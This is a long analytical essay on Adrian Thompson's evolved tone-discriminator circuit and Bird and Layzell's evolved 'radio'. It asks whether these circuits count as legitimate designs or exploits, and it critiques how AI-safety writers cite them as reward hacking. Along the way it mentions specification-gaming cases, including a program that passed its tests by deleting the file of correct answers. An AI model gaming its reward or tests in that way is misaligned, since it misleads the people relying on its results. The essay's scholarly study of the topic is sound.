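Bird and Layzell do not say how many of these circuits there were, or whether they accounted for all ten unsuccessful runs. Popular accounts give different versions. Salon mentions a few successful oscillators and one radio. Graham-Rowe leaves out the successful oscillators and describes the radio as the winner, which makes it sound as though the whole experiment went wrong, when half of the runs had produced what Layzell wanted.

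According to Bird and Layzell, outputs with rapidly fluctuating frequencies could do well on a formula that rewards steadiness because the signals were stable enough over the 2 milliseconds of sampling. An experimenter using an oscilloscope can watch for much longer than that. The converter may also have helped. It needed a few milliseconds to settle, so it probably could not follow very quick changes in frequency, and its output would have looked steadier than the signal was.

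However, one lucky reading may not have been enough for a circuit to survive. In one of Layzell's NOT-gate runs, some circuits scored surprisingly well once and then did badly when the program retested them in the next generation. If the best circuits in the oscillator runs were also retested, the unstable ones must have kept picking up a usable signal, which suggests that its source was present much of the time.

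### How a circuit board can receive radio signals

Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals already present in the air. A circuit needs an aerial and an input with a very high impedance to do this.

An aerial is a conductor in which passing radio waves produce a small voltage. A short aerial can supply very little current, so the circuit connected to it must draw very little. The circuit's input impedance measures how strongly its input resists drawing current. The signal voltage divides between the aerial's own impedance and the input impedance, with the larger share going to the larger impedance.

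Suppose a short piece of metal picks up a 25 kHz signal as weakly as if a one-picofarad capacitor linked it to the source. At that frequency, the capacitor's impedance is about 6 million ohms. An input of 10,000 ohms would receive less than 0.2 per cent of the voltage, leaving the transistors almost nothing to amplify. An input of 100 million ohms would receive nearly all of the voltage.

The board's copper tracks could serve as the aerial. According to Bird and Layzell, the circuits used tracks connected to an open semiconductor switch as their input. Such a switch does not break the connection completely, because its impedance is very high but finite. They put it at 100 million ohms or more. On their account, a 0 in the bit string, which meant "no connection" to the experimenter, left the circuit with an extremely sensitive input, and the transistors amplified the signals that arrived there.

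Layzell's test did not feed that input or any other signal to the circuits. A floating input tends to pick up interference, so conventional designers tie unused inputs to a fixed voltage. Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, an article for artists interested in interactive works, attribute the radio's behaviour to relaxing engineering constraints like this one.

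Salon's description of the hum from a computer passing "straight through the circuit" and into the oscilloscope leaves out the amplification. From the beginning, the first term of the fitness function had rewarded circuits for amplifying weak signals. A circuit that amplified noise well was already close to being a receiver, and could raise its score sharply if some of the noise had a fairly steady frequency in the right range.

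The circuits' response to a nearby hand was evidence of the high impedance. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the steady part of the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board. It stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person was earthed. An electrometer, which measures electric charge while drawing almost no current, responds in the same way. A person's body usually carries some static charge, which shifts the voltage of nearby metal. Earthing the person drains the charge and removes the shift. If the input drew much current, the shift would disappear almost at once.

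The response to a charged hand is good evidence that circuits on the board could have inputs of very high impedance, but weaker evidence about the radio. Bird and Layzell report the effect in "many of the non-oscillating circuits" without saying whether these included every circuit they identified as a receiver. In addition, a charged hand changes a steady voltage, while a radio signal alternates thousands of times a second. The same input could respond to both, but its response to a hand does not show where the alternating signal came from.

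### The evidence that the signals came from PCs

Layzell directly observed that some circuits scored well, that their outputs were weak and unsteady, and that many non-oscillating circuits reacted to a hand. The rest of the explanation is inference. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals, but in the next sentence they state without qualification that PCs in the laboratory generated those signals. Their abstract also refers to nearby PCs, while their introduction refers to a single nearby PC.

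The obvious check would have been to switch off the PCs one by one and watch the output. Even the PC that ran the genetic algorithm could have been switched off, provided that the board could hold its switch settings without it. Bird and Layzell don't report doing this, although in the same paper they do report what happened to some other circuits when a soldering iron was disconnected. They also don't describe putting the board in a metal enclosure to block radio waves, or measuring the PCs' emissions to see whether their frequency matched the circuits' output. They don't give the frequency of the emissions or say which part of a PC produced them.

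Graham-Rowe writes that "exhaustive testing" showed that a long track on the board had acted as the antenna. Layzell may well have done more tests than the conference paper had room for, but Graham-Rowe does not describe them. The result he reports also identifies the antenna but not the source of the signal.

Without a switch-off test, other explanations remain possible. The board was wired to the PC that set its switches and recorded the scores, so interference could have reached the circuits through cables instead of through the air. In that case a PC would still have supplied the signal, but the circuit would not really have been a radio. Part of the output may also have been noise from the circuits' own transistors, since a high-gain amplifier with a floating input produces a lot of noise. But noise alone would be unlikely to look steady for 2 milliseconds at a time, and even less likely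 to do so in repeated tests.

Reception from nearby PCs is still the most likely explanation. Computers emit radio-frequency interference, the board had long tracks and inputs of very high impedance, and the search had been rewarding amplifiers. The people who proposed the explanation had also examined the circuits. But the case for it rests on how well these facts fit together, and the published evidence is weaker than the confident retellings suggest. It is much more certain that the circuits were not stable oscillators, because Layzell saw this on the oscilloscope.

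It is also unclear how the receivers evolved. Bird told Graham-Rowe that "probably one sudden key mutation" allowed a circuit to pick up radio frequencies. Bird and Layzell published no evolutionary history of the radio like the one for the tone discriminator, so there is no record of what the circuit's ancestors did before they began to receive radio signals, or of how much their scores rose when they did.

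## The case that both circuits are legitimate designs

Thompson, Bird and Layzell all published these circuits as good results for unconstrained evolution. They knew that the circuits relied on effects no conventional designer would have used, and they thought the circuits were worth reporting for that reason.

Thompson specified only what the tone discriminator's output should do, and by the end of the run the output did it. He wanted the physical behaviour of the silicon to "be used freely". Xilinx meant the cells for digital logic, but Thompson set the task, and he deliberately dropped the requirement that they behave as logic gates. A critic who calls the circuit an exploit because they don't is applying a rule that wasn't part of the task.

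### Constraints that only a human designer needs

Thompson dropped the design rules because he thought only human designers needed them. The rules let an engineer design a timer without thinking about the transistors inside it, but they also limit what the circuit can do. A gate that settles in 5 nanoseconds has to wait for the next clock tick, and the circuit makes no use of the voltages between logic 0 and 1. A genetic algorithm that measures real circuits doesn't need these limits.

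He could also point to people who had designed circuits by hand in a similar spirit. In 1949, Grey Walter's robot "tortoises" produced sophisticated behaviour from a few valves and relays, which he allowed to interact more freely than usual. Carver Mead later designed analogue chips around what semiconductor structures naturally do, instead of choosing functions first and then trying to make the silicon perform them.

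The argument is incomplete. Besides making circuits predictable on paper, the rules help one design work on every chip of the same model and at different temperatures, and evolution on a single chip does nothing to replace that help. Thompson called this the outstanding problem with his approach, but he proposed to solve it by testing candidates under more varied conditions, without bringing the rules back.

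Thompson's position was roughly that a circuit may use any physical effect, provided that its output does the task. He rejected circuits that scored by copying their input. His tone discriminator meets that standard, but the radio does not, so Bird and Layzell had to defend it on other grounds.

### The radio as a new sensor

Bird and Layzell wanted to know how living things come to sense something that their ancestors could not. They call a sensor novel if it responds to a feature of the surroundings that the organism had not used before. Other researchers had used genetic algorithms to improve sensors, for example by varying how many a simulated robot had, but Bird and Layzell thought none of this work explained where new kinds of sensor come from.

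Their example from nature is the mammalian ear, which evolved without hearing as a goal. One of its bones was part of the gills in fish and later propped up the jaw. In four-legged animals it also transmitted vibrations, and it gradually became finer and less firmly attached, which helped it do this. Mammals then evolved a new jaw joint, and older parts of the jaw became the other two bones of the middle ear. The three bones carry vibrations from the eardrum to a smaller membrane at the entrance to the inner ear. In a cat, the eardrum has about 35 times the area of this membrane, so the same force produces a much higher pressure on the membrane.

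The biologist François Jacob compared evolution to tinkering, and Bird and Layzell argue that unconstrained hardware evolution is also more like tinkering than engineering. An engineer starts with a clear goal, looks for the best solution, and insulates the parts of a system from each other to prevent side effects. A tinkerer often has no goal, uses whatever is available, and finds new uses for old parts.

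Bird and Layzell give three conditions that a device must meet before selection can turn it into a new sensor. It must exist in the physical world, its basic components must have no fixed functions, and those components must be sensitive to a wide range of stimuli. Layzell's board met all three. It stood in a laboratory with working PCs nearby. Layzell had installed the switches to connect wires and the copper tracks to carry signals between components, but nothing forced a circuit to use them that way. By their account, an open switch and a track became a radio input. The components also responded to much more than the signals an engineer would deliberately send them, as the effect of a nearby hand showed.

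On this view, the radio is valuable because nobody set out to make one. Layzell had put nothing about radio waves into the program, and the circuits came to use them only through selection. Bird and Layzell call such a device "epistemically autonomous", meaning that the experimenter has not decided in advance which channels of information it can use.

### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in this way. Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), invented the device and presented it in 1958. He put several small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a power supply that could deliver only a limited current.

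Where the current is strongest, iron comes out of the solution and forms a thread between electrodes. The thread conducts better than the liquid, so more current flows along it. A thread that carries no current tends to dissolve again. Because the total current is limited, the threads compete for it. Pask attached output devices to some of the electrodes to see how the system was responding, and rewarded it by increasing the current. This let more threads grow, but he did not specify what form they should take.

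In *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (2008), Bird and Di Paolo retell the story of the first ear as Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer remembered it. One night in 1956 or 1957, the two men cut pieces out of the threads and watched them grow back. They wanted a harder test, and Pask suggested making it a "survival requirement" for the cell to respond to sound. They hung a microphone out of an upstairs window to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street. Pask, watching the cell, announced, "It's growing an ear." He later trained a cell for about half a day until it could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, and grew others that could detect magnetism or differences in acidity.

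There is little evidence for this precedent. Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the cell, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. It is also unclear how the sound reached the dish. If the microphone's signal arrived as an electric current, the cell was responding to an input the experimenters had wired up for it, which is much less like growing an ear.

Pask and Beer chose sound as the stimulus for the ear and left open only the structure that would detect it. Layzell chose neither the stimulus nor the structure for the radio, which makes it a better example of Bird and Layzell's own idea. But unlike Pask's ear, the radio did not do what its experimenter wanted.

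### Why they thought a simulation could not do this

Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a new sensor in simulation is practically impossible, because the programmer has to decide beforehand how the surroundings can affect the device. They consider the objection that a simulated creature might begin to respond to something it had previously ignored, which would be new from the creature's perspective. They answer that choosing a stimulus from a finite list drawn up by someone else is not constructing a sensor.

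Bird and Layzell support this with a point from the biologist Richard Lewontin. There are infinitely many ways to divide the world into ecological niches, and only the presence of an organism shows which divisions are really niches. They say the same of stimuli. A PC's emissions were not a stimulus for anything on Layzell's board until a circuit responded to them.

This is convincing as a claim about what is practical. In principle, a very detailed simulation of the laboratory's electromagnetic fields could let a simulated track pick up interference that the programmer had included for another reason, but nobody would build one to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors. Layzell's own simulation could not reproduce the oscillators that worked.

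### From silicon to liquid crystal

Harding, Miller and Rietman, in *Evolution in Materio*, concluded from Thompson's work that if a digital chip could contain a timer nobody had put there, other materials might contain useful devices too. They used their title as the name for this new line of research.

One argument for searching in physical material is that the search can only find things that are physically possible, and nobody has to calculate anything in advance. Another is that effects that engineers normally try to remove may be useful. Harding and colleagues cite a simulation by Thompson and Wasshuber of transistors that switch by moving single electrons. Simulations of these devices typically assume absolute zero. Thompson and Wasshuber set theirs about a third of a degree higher, where random thermal motion disturbs the electrons, and evolution produced a logic gate that used the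 disturbance.

Harding and Miller tried the idea on an ordinary liquid crystal display. They took the display off its controller and laid it on a version of the evolvable motherboard with 64 contacts. Each contact could be left unconnected or joined to one of eight lines. One line carried the input signal, one led to the recorder, one was earthed, and the other five supplied fixed voltages between −10 and +10 V. The genetic algorithm chose the connections and the voltages.

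The task was a variation on Thompson's. The output had to stay below 0.1 V when the input was a 100 Hz square wave and above 0.1 V when it was a 5 kHz one, and the score was the percentage of samples on the correct side. Thompson's attempts to score circuits against a threshold had failed. The program kept 40 candidates, made five mutations in each new one, and did not use recombination. A run lasted up to 100 generations of about a minute each.

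Some runs failed. In the result Harding and colleagues present, the output was high most of the time for the 5 kHz tone and low for the 100 Hz tone, but it was unstable. A successful configuration stopped working when they reloaded it, although two or three more generations of evolution got it working again. They assumed that the display was acting as a network of resistors and capacitors, but acknowledged that they had not proved the liquid crystal was responsible. The experiment made Thompson's idea look more general, but the display was much worse at discriminating tones than his circuit.

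### Training networks on imperfect devices

A similar idea now has a larger following in machine learning. A physical neural network uses a device's adjustable physical properties as its weights, the values a neural network learns. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), a review published in *Nature* in 2025, describes two approaches. Some researchers build hardware that reproduces the arithmetic of a digital network operation by operation. Others train whatever computation the hardware does most naturally, which is very close to what Thompson wanted from silicon.

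A common way to train these devices is to make a digital model of the hardware, train the model, and transfer the weights. But the model leaves out some of the noise, misalignment and manufacturing flaws, so the weights may work less well on the real device. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of materials for such networks, lists this "reality gap" as one of the method's main limitations. *Metadevices that compute* (2026), a review of optical devices, recommends including disorder, noise and drift in the model that the system learns, as well as correcting for them afterwards.

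Training on the device itself avoids the problem. In *Remotely programming the weights of a spintronic neural network* (2026), researchers changed the settings of a network of magnetic components, measured its error, and kept the new settings if the error fell. This is much like a genetic algorithm with a population of one, and it needs no model of the hardware. The network told two makes of drone apart with 100 per cent test accuracy. Momeni and colleagues include genetic algorithms among such methods, but warn that they are typically slow because the number of updates grows with the number of weights.

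Thompson and Layzell suspected that an unplanned capacitance was timing the pulses in the tone discriminator. In the closest parallel, engineers at the University of Twente used capacitance deliberately. *In-materia speech recognition* (Zolfagharinejad, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) describes how they passed recordings of speech through a tiny silicon device with eight electrodes. The group had earlier designed its measuring circuit to cancel the effect of stray capacitance, but this time it kept 10 to 100 picofarads at the output as a memory, whose charge took about a millisecond to change. A second analogue chip classified the results, and together the two devices recognised spoken digits with 96.2 per cent accuracy. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Analogue speech recognition based on physical computing*.

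Hardware flaws are not always useful, however. Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, trained two identical grids of transistors that act as adjustable resistors. Both grids receive the same input. One produces its output O freely, while the equipment holds the output of the other slightly closer to the correct answer L, at

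O + η(L − O)

where η is more than 0 and at most 1. Circuitry at each resistor then changes its setting in proportion to V_F² − V_C², where V_F is the voltage across the resistor in the free grid and V_C is the voltage across its twin. Once the output is correct, the two voltages are equal and the changes should stop.

In the real network, small constant errors in the circuitry kept the settings drifting. When the group alternated between two tasks and spent long enough on each, the network got worse at one while it trained on the other. A modified training procedure greatly reduced the problem without a digital model. Training had to overcome these flaws, whereas the tone discriminator seems to have needed its unexplained physics to work at all.

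### The black-box defence

Jason Lohn, who led the Evolvable Systems Group at NASA's Ames Research Center, defended evolved designs on more practical grounds. In 2004 he told Salon that electrical engineers were dividing into two schools. Engineers in the first want a black box that does X, Y and Z, and if evolution provides it, they say, "I don't care what's in it as long as it works." Those in the second need to understand what is inside, and Lohn said his field couldn't really help them. Researchers at Ames had evolved an antenna for a NASA satellite that looked like a bent paper clip and fitted inside a cubic inch. Lohn described antenna design as a "black art" that engineers learn by trial and error, even though Maxwell's equations describe the physics.

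The Twente devices give this attitude some support. Researchers used them for years believing that charge hopped between impurity atoms in the silicon. Kareem, Cassola and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Charge-Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*, found a different explanation for how the devices behave at room temperature. Defects at the surface trap most of the mobile charge, and the useful behaviour comes from newly injected charge interacting with the fixed charge that remains. Earlier versions needed liquid-nitrogen cooling because a cleaning and heating treatment had removed too many of these defects.

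The devices had worked even though the theory was probably wrong. But the group learned from the better theory how to control the effect, and used it to draw up guidelines for making the devices with standard chip processes. An engineer who never studies how a device works misses such knowledge.

Lohn's argument works well for the tone discriminator, at least under the conditions in which it evolved, but it does not work for the radio. A customer who ordered a 25 kHz oscillator and did not care how it worked would still connect it to an oscilloscope and find a weak signal with a fluctuating frequency.

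### A new sensor is not an oscillator

The main objection to calling both circuits legitimate is that Layzell wanted an oscillator, and a circuit that amplifies a signal from somewhere else is not one, however original it is. Bird and Layzell's three conditions explain how a circuit could become a sensor, but they don't change the task. Neither does the comparison with the ear, because the jaw bones weren't evolving toward a goal, whereas Layzell had a target frequency.

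Bird and Layzell can reply that they never presented the radio as a finished oscillator. They report ten successful oscillators, discuss the radio separately, and say plainly that evolution "had taken advantage of the fact that the fitness function rewarded amplifiers". A circuit can be a real finding about evolution without being a usable product, and the title of their paper refers to implications for modelling the evolution of sensors. Bird later told Salon that he saw the radio as an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment that shapes how people think about a problem.

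That is a fair description of the paper, but it defends the radio as a discovery, and the radio still failed as an oscillator. The radio is also unusual as a sensor. Pask's ear could tell two tones apart, and animals use hearing to find out what is around them, whereas the radio only amplified what it received. It scored well because the signal happened to resemble the output Layzell wanted. But Bird and Layzell's more general point holds even if the signal came through a cable, because selection had still made a circuit depend on something in its surroundings that nobody had thought to include in the design.

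## The case that the circuits are exploits

Early press coverage treated the radio as an invention. In 2002, Boing Boing repeated part of Graham-Rowe's New Scientist story under the headline *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio*.

The charge of cheating came two years later, when the reporter Sam Williams wrote in Salon that the circuit had "hacked the system by becoming a radio", and contrasted it with designs that "play within the rules". Layzell described his reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor", which led him to the comparison with an inventive child. Williams doesn't quote Layzell or Bird calling the circuit a cheat. If anything, Layzell's comparison is more favorable to the radio than his paper was, because the child solves the problem, whereas he and Bird did not count the radio among their successful oscillators.

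Writers on AI safety later used the radio as an example of reward hacking. (Reward guides the training of a learning program as fitness guides a genetic algorithm.) In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined a reward hack as an easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They wrote that genetic algorithms often produce "unexpected but formally correct solutions", such as a timekeeping circuit that turned into a radio. They also cited a paper by Thompson there, but did not describe his circuit or explain what was wrong with it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a mathematical treatment of the subject, also cites the radio paper.

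Both circuits appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind compiled and that anyone can submit cases to. The "Oscillator" entry describes a genetic algorithm that was meant to produce an oscillator but produced a radio instead. The "Logic gate" entry describes Thompson's circuit as having "a disconnected logic gate that was necessary for it to function", and credits the example to a 2018 blog post by Alex Irpan. Boing Boing later reprinted the radio's entry next to one about a program that passed its tests by deleting the file of correct answers. Krakovna and her colleagues discussed neither circuit in their 2020 article on specification gaming.

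*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes Thompson's circuit but not the radio. The circuit appears under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", in a part of the collection for "legitimate solutions" that went beyond what the experimenters expected. The collection has two other groups of anecdotes, one for badly chosen fitness functions and one for bugs in software or hardware.

Dharna and colleagues give the longest of these accounts of the radio. They place it under "Exploiting Environmental Weaknesses" and call what it did cheating. Dharna's co-authors include Krakovna, as well as Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who helped organize the 2018 collection. So this small group of researchers has classified Thompson's circuit both as a valid solution and as gaming, but has consistently classified the radio as gaming.

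### The argument and its premises

Most of these accounts are only a sentence or a paragraph long, and none gives a full argument for its verdict on the circuits. Together, though, they suggest a strong one. It has four premises:

1. The circuit reached a high score.
2. It did not serve the purpose behind the score.
3. It depended on something that merely happened to be in the laboratory.
4. Nobody who had ordered such a circuit would accept it on delivery.

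The radio fits the description of an exploit well. Bird and Layzell confirm that it scored high, but it did not do the difficult part of the task, which was to time intervals of 40 microseconds without a capacitor. In Dharna and colleagues' phrase, evolution had succeeded by "outsourcing the signal generation to its environment". Bird and Layzell, who had asked for an oscillator, did not count the radio as one.

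The third premise is the weakest for the radio, because Bird and Layzell reported no test of where the signal came from. But the argument holds even if the signal didn't come from the PCs, because the circuit still failed to generate a stable 25 kHz output.

A defender could reply that Layzell chose to reward amplified noise and got it. That explains how the radio arose, but doesn't make it an oscillator. Calling the circuit an exploit also doesn't imply that Layzell was careless. He had tried a stricter formula and found that it gave the search nowhere to start. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about reward functions in general. They write that experienced researchers expect most of them to have loopholes, though it is tempting to blame the designer.

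Krakovna and colleagues observe that the same behaviour can look good or bad depending on what the researcher wants. A loophole is a sign that the algorithm works well if the researcher is testing how inventive it is, but a failure if the researcher needs the task done. Layzell was studying evolution and also wanted an oscillator, which may be why he felt both respect and amusement.

The argument is much weaker for Thompson's circuit. The first premise holds, but the second is false on any ordinary reading of the task. The circuit told the two tones apart, and it also sorted frequencies not used in its evolution. A circuit that had only found a quirk in the scoring would be unlikely to do that.

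The third premise is largely true, because the circuit relied on peculiarities of one region of one chip. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the customer. Thompson was happy with the result, but a manufacturer who needed ten thousand copies would have rejected it.

That manufacturer's complaint is the best reason to call the circuit an exploit. Engineers who ask for a circuit design normally assume that other people can build it. Thompson's test measured performance on one part of one chip, so it was at best a proxy for whether the design works in general. Like the radio, the circuit did well on the proxy but not on the larger requirement. The argument is serious, but it assumes that Thompson's task included working on other chips. The retellings mention the circuit's narrow range but don't argue that he had asked for a wider one.

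Some of Layzell's other circuits help show how much the third premise can prove. Bird and Layzell report that in earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to 0 V, and stopped working when it was unplugged. Some evolved oscillators worked properly until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. These oscillators depended on an accident of the laboratory at least as strange as a nearby PC, yet the accounts that call the radio a cheat don't mention them. An engineer would call them unreliable, but they did oscillate. Dependence on the laboratory is therefore a reason to distrust a circuit, but it doesn't make the circuit an exploit without the second premise.

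### How the retellings differ from the papers

The radio was a less impressive exploit than the retellings suggest. According to the original paper, its output was faint and unsteady. Salon contrasts it with circuits that used internal feedback loops "to reach the desired frequency", which suggests that the radio reached that frequency by other means. Amodei and colleagues write of a PC's "regular RF emissions", which also suggests a steady signal.

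Layzell could tell something was wrong from the output alone, but a clean signal would have made the radio much harder to detect. An engineer could have seen a perfect 25 kHz wave on an oscilloscope and approved the circuit, and would have had to trace the signal's source to find anything wrong.

Dharna and colleagues mention the fluctuating frequency, but they also say the radio had a "near-perfect fitness score". Bird and Layzell write only that its fitness was high. Their formula has no perfect score, because a larger amplitude always adds to the total.

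Good oscillators also seem to have scored higher than the radio under the formula. Bird and Layzell do not publish the scores, but we can work out some limits if amplitude counts in volts. A perfectly steady signal at exactly 25 kHz scores 3 V for frequency. The strongest of the unstable outputs was about 50 millivolts, so a radio could score no more than about 3.05 V, even with full marks for frequency. The weakest output that qualified as a successful oscillator was 100 millivolts. If its frequency was steady but off target by the full 1 per cent, it would score 2.97 V for frequency and 0.1 V for amplitude, or 3.07 V in total.

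The margin is small, but the radio's figure assumes a frequency that was exactly right and never varied. By this calculation, the radio does not fit Amodei and colleagues' description of a solution that formally maximizes the objective. A steady oscillator would have scored higher, and the runs that ended with a radio had failed to find one. The radio is more like the local optimum in which Thompson's early search got stuck than like the product of an objective whose best solutions are all bad.

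The exploit reading also looks stronger when accounts leave out the ten working oscillators, as Amodei and colleagues, Krakovna's list and Dharna and colleagues all do. Their readers would conclude that Layzell asked for an oscillator and got only a radio. The radio does show that the formula had a loophole, but half of the runs produced real oscillators, so the experiment is much weaker evidence than these accounts suggest that a search will take a loophole whenever there is one.

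Dharna and colleagues also change the purpose of the experiment. They say Bird and Layzell wanted to test whether evolution could use unmodelled physical properties, and withheld capacitors to force an unusual solution. Bird and Layzell's stated reason for leaving out capacitors was practical. The change undermines Dharna and colleagues' verdict of cheating, because the radio would have passed such a test.

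Dharna and colleagues also chose an awkward category for the radio. The category covers cases in which the objective may be sound and an agent reaches its goal by means the designers overlooked. But the radio never reached the goal, and they attribute its score to a fitness function that rewarded noise. By their own definitions, the radio fits at least as well among their examples of flawed objectives.

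The retellings of Thompson's experiment exaggerate something different, the circuit's sensitivity to temperature. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* says the circuit worked only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory. Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* includes a recognizable version of the story, "Goldilocks Electronics", with the temperature limit as its punchline. Thompson did find that the boundary between high and low tones moved with temperature, and that the circuit worked less well elsewhere on the chip. These are real weaknesses, but they are matters of degree, and "only" makes them sound absolute.

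Many circuits badly designed by people drift when the room warms up, and this doesn't fool anyone. Sensitivity to temperature looks like a trick in Wired's item because the item also appears alongside programs that took advantage of flaws in a video game or fooled the people training them.

The "Logic gate" entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* also doesn't identify any intended outcome that Thompson's circuit failed to achieve, and a case of gaming has to miss the intended outcome. The entry describes only a strange way of working. Its claim about the disconnected gate is roughly right, since clamping one such cell severely degraded the circuit.

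### Exploiting physics and being an exploit

Part of the confusion comes from the word "exploit". As a verb, it can mean to make use of something, as a mining company exploits a seam of coal. Bird and Layzell use it this way, without implying cheating, when they hope that evolution will discover electronic tricks "not yet exploited by conventional design" and when they write of specialized organisms exploiting stable environments.

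Jason Lohn of NASA used the verb similarly when he told Salon that evolution will "exploit anything you put within its reach". He was talking about experiments in which researchers had mistakenly powered circuits through a faulty wire. When they repaired the wire, many of the most promising circuits stopped working. These circuits had only adapted to the conditions the researchers gave them, though Lohn called evolution "sneaky".

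The noun "exploit" is harsher than the verb, and someone who applies it to a circuit has already judged the circuit. In computer security, an exploit is a way of using a flaw to make a system do something its owners did not want.

The verb "exploit" can also imply a judgement, depending on its object. Exploiting a loophole or a weakness means using something that should not have been available. But every chip exploits the electrical properties of silicon, and nobody considers a conventional oscillator a cheat for exploiting the slow charging of a capacitor.

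*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* uses "exploit" in two distinct senses. In its section on badly chosen fitness functions, "exploits" are loopholes like those that clever lawyers find. Later, it says Thompson's circuit "exploited manufacturing peculiarities" of the chip, but classes the circuit as a valid solution. Krakovna's list describes the circuit in nearly the same words, "exploiting peculiarities of the hardware", but the list is a catalogue of gaming, so readers will naturally take the phrase as the reason the circuit is included.

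Thompson's circuit exploited the physics of the chip, but that alone does not make it an exploit. For that, either the physics must have been off limits or the circuit must have failed to perform the task. The list contains no argument for either premise, and the circuit is classified there as an exploit only by being placed among the other examples.

Dharna and colleagues' verdict on the radio is more defensible, but they reinforce it in a similar way. They quote Bird and Layzell as saying that evolution had taken advantage of a fitness function that rewarded amplifiers and then, after an ellipsis, that hardware evolution will "potentially exploit any physical characteristic" that affects a circuit. Dharna and colleagues' next sentence begins "Cheating in this way". The first quoted sentence does support the charge that the radio exploited its fitness function. But the second is a general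 remark about evolved circuits, including ones that worked. It comes from a later section of the original paper, directly after the cases of the oscilloscope and the soldering iron, and Bird and Layzell go on to discuss what engineers would lose by preventing such behaviour.

In Thompson's experiment, the circuits that deserve to be called exploits are the early ones that scored points by copying their input. Neither Krakovna's entry nor the 2018 collection mentions them.

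## What the designers had asked for, and whether they got it

The aims the researchers wrote down and the precautions they built into their tests are better evidence of whether a circuit did what its designer wanted than a high score is. A high score can't show this, because a circuit that exploits the scoring formula also scores well.

### Thompson's task and the finished circuit

Thompson had asked for an output of +5 V as soon as one tone was present and 0 V for the other, with no clock and no components outside the chip. He wrote that the photograph from generation 3,500 shows "the perfect desired behaviour", and once the last rare spikes had gone, he could see no fault on the oscilloscope.

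Thompson's formula rewards the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Since the output ranges from 0 to 5 V, the difference can reach 5 V only if the output stays high throughout one tone and low throughout the other, which is what Thompson wanted. He says the finished circuit has a digital output because maximising the formula required one. Many poor circuits can get part of the score, but a circuit that gets the maximum performs the intended function.

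The circuit falls slightly short of the "as soon as" requirement. It distinguishes the tones only when the high half of a wave ends, which for the 1 kHz tone is about 500 microseconds after the input rises. An ideal circuit could recognise that tone after little more than 50 microseconds, when a 10 kHz wave would already have fallen. The extra delay is less than a thousandth of a half-second burst, so it barely affects the score, and Thompson could not see it.

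There is also a small doubt about whether Thompson's circuit used "no components outside the chip". Thompson kept an oscilloscope connected to the output pin throughout the run, and some of Layzell's circuits later turned out to work only with an oscilloscope connected. But the chip's input/output circuitry separates the pins from the cells, so the oscilloscope is unlikely to have helped Thompson's circuit measure time.

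### Layzell's task and the radio

Bird and Layzell say they wanted to evolve "an oscillator of a precise frequency without using capacitors". The radio's frequency was not precise, because it fluctuated rapidly. By their explanation, the radio was not an oscillator either, because the oscillation came from outside the circuit.

Bird and Layzell's evolved radio did work without capacitors, but it failed the purpose of leaving them out, which was to avoid parts outside the chip. As a receiver, it needed a transmitter outside the chip, which here was a whole PC.

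The ten successful circuits did what Layzell wanted. Their frequencies were within 250 Hz of the target and their outputs were at least 100 millivolts. Neither figure appears in the fitness function, and Bird and Layzell don't say whether they chose them before the runs or reported what the good circuits achieved. If they chose the figures afterwards, they are weaker evidence of what Layzell originally asked for.

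In the first news story, published in 2002, Graham-Rowe wrote that the circuit "had cheated, relaying oscillations generated elsewhere", so the charge of cheating predates Salon's article by two years. He assumed that an oscillator must generate its own signal. But he defined an oscillator only by its output, a repetitive electronic signal, and a good enough receiver would meet that definition.

### What the 60 Hz floor shows

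The strongest evidence of what Layzell meant by oscillation is that the fitness function gives a circuit no credit for frequency at or below 60 Hz. Bird and Layzell say they chose this limit to make sure the converter was "detecting oscillation and not mains hum".

Mains hum is itself a regular signal that swings back and forth 50 times a second. If any regular signal at the output counted as oscillation, hum would count too, and Bird and Layzell's contrast between the two would make no sense. They presumably meant oscillation produced by the circuit.

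The floor can't have made much practical difference. Without it, a steady 50 Hz hum would have earned 50/25,000 of the full frequency score, or 0.2 per cent, which is about 6 millivolts on a scale of 3 volts. Layzell is unlikely to have excluded hum only because its frequency was wrong, since the formula already gave almost nothing for a frequency that far from the target. That also isn't the reason he and Bird gave.

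A better reply is that Layzell ruled out only hum, and that this allowed everything else. But that assumes he could have excluded other received signals in the same way, and he couldn't. A frequency limit works against hum because nobody wanted a 50 Hz circuit, but a limit that excluded received signals near 25 kHz would also have excluded the oscillators he wanted. He would have needed a different kind of test, such as screening the board or switching off the PCs, to tell received signals from oscillation.

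The reply is stronger when it turns to the rest of the formula. The floor denied a circuit that amplified hum any credit for frequency, but the circuit kept its credit for amplitude, because Layzell needed to reward amplifiers of any kind to get the search started. He was therefore willing to let ambient signals earn points, but only as amplification. The radio earned most of its score from the frequency term, which he had tried to reserve for oscillators.

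This shows what Layzell was trying to measure, but not that he had thought about radio signals from PCs. Whether or not he had foreseen them, a received signal was not what he wanted to measure.

### How the formula ranks a received signal

Bird and Layzell don't publish the radio's frequencies, but made-up figures can show how a received signal could beat a real oscillator. Suppose three circuits have outputs of equal amplitude, so that only the frequency term matters. Leaving out the constant that converts hertz to volts, this term is

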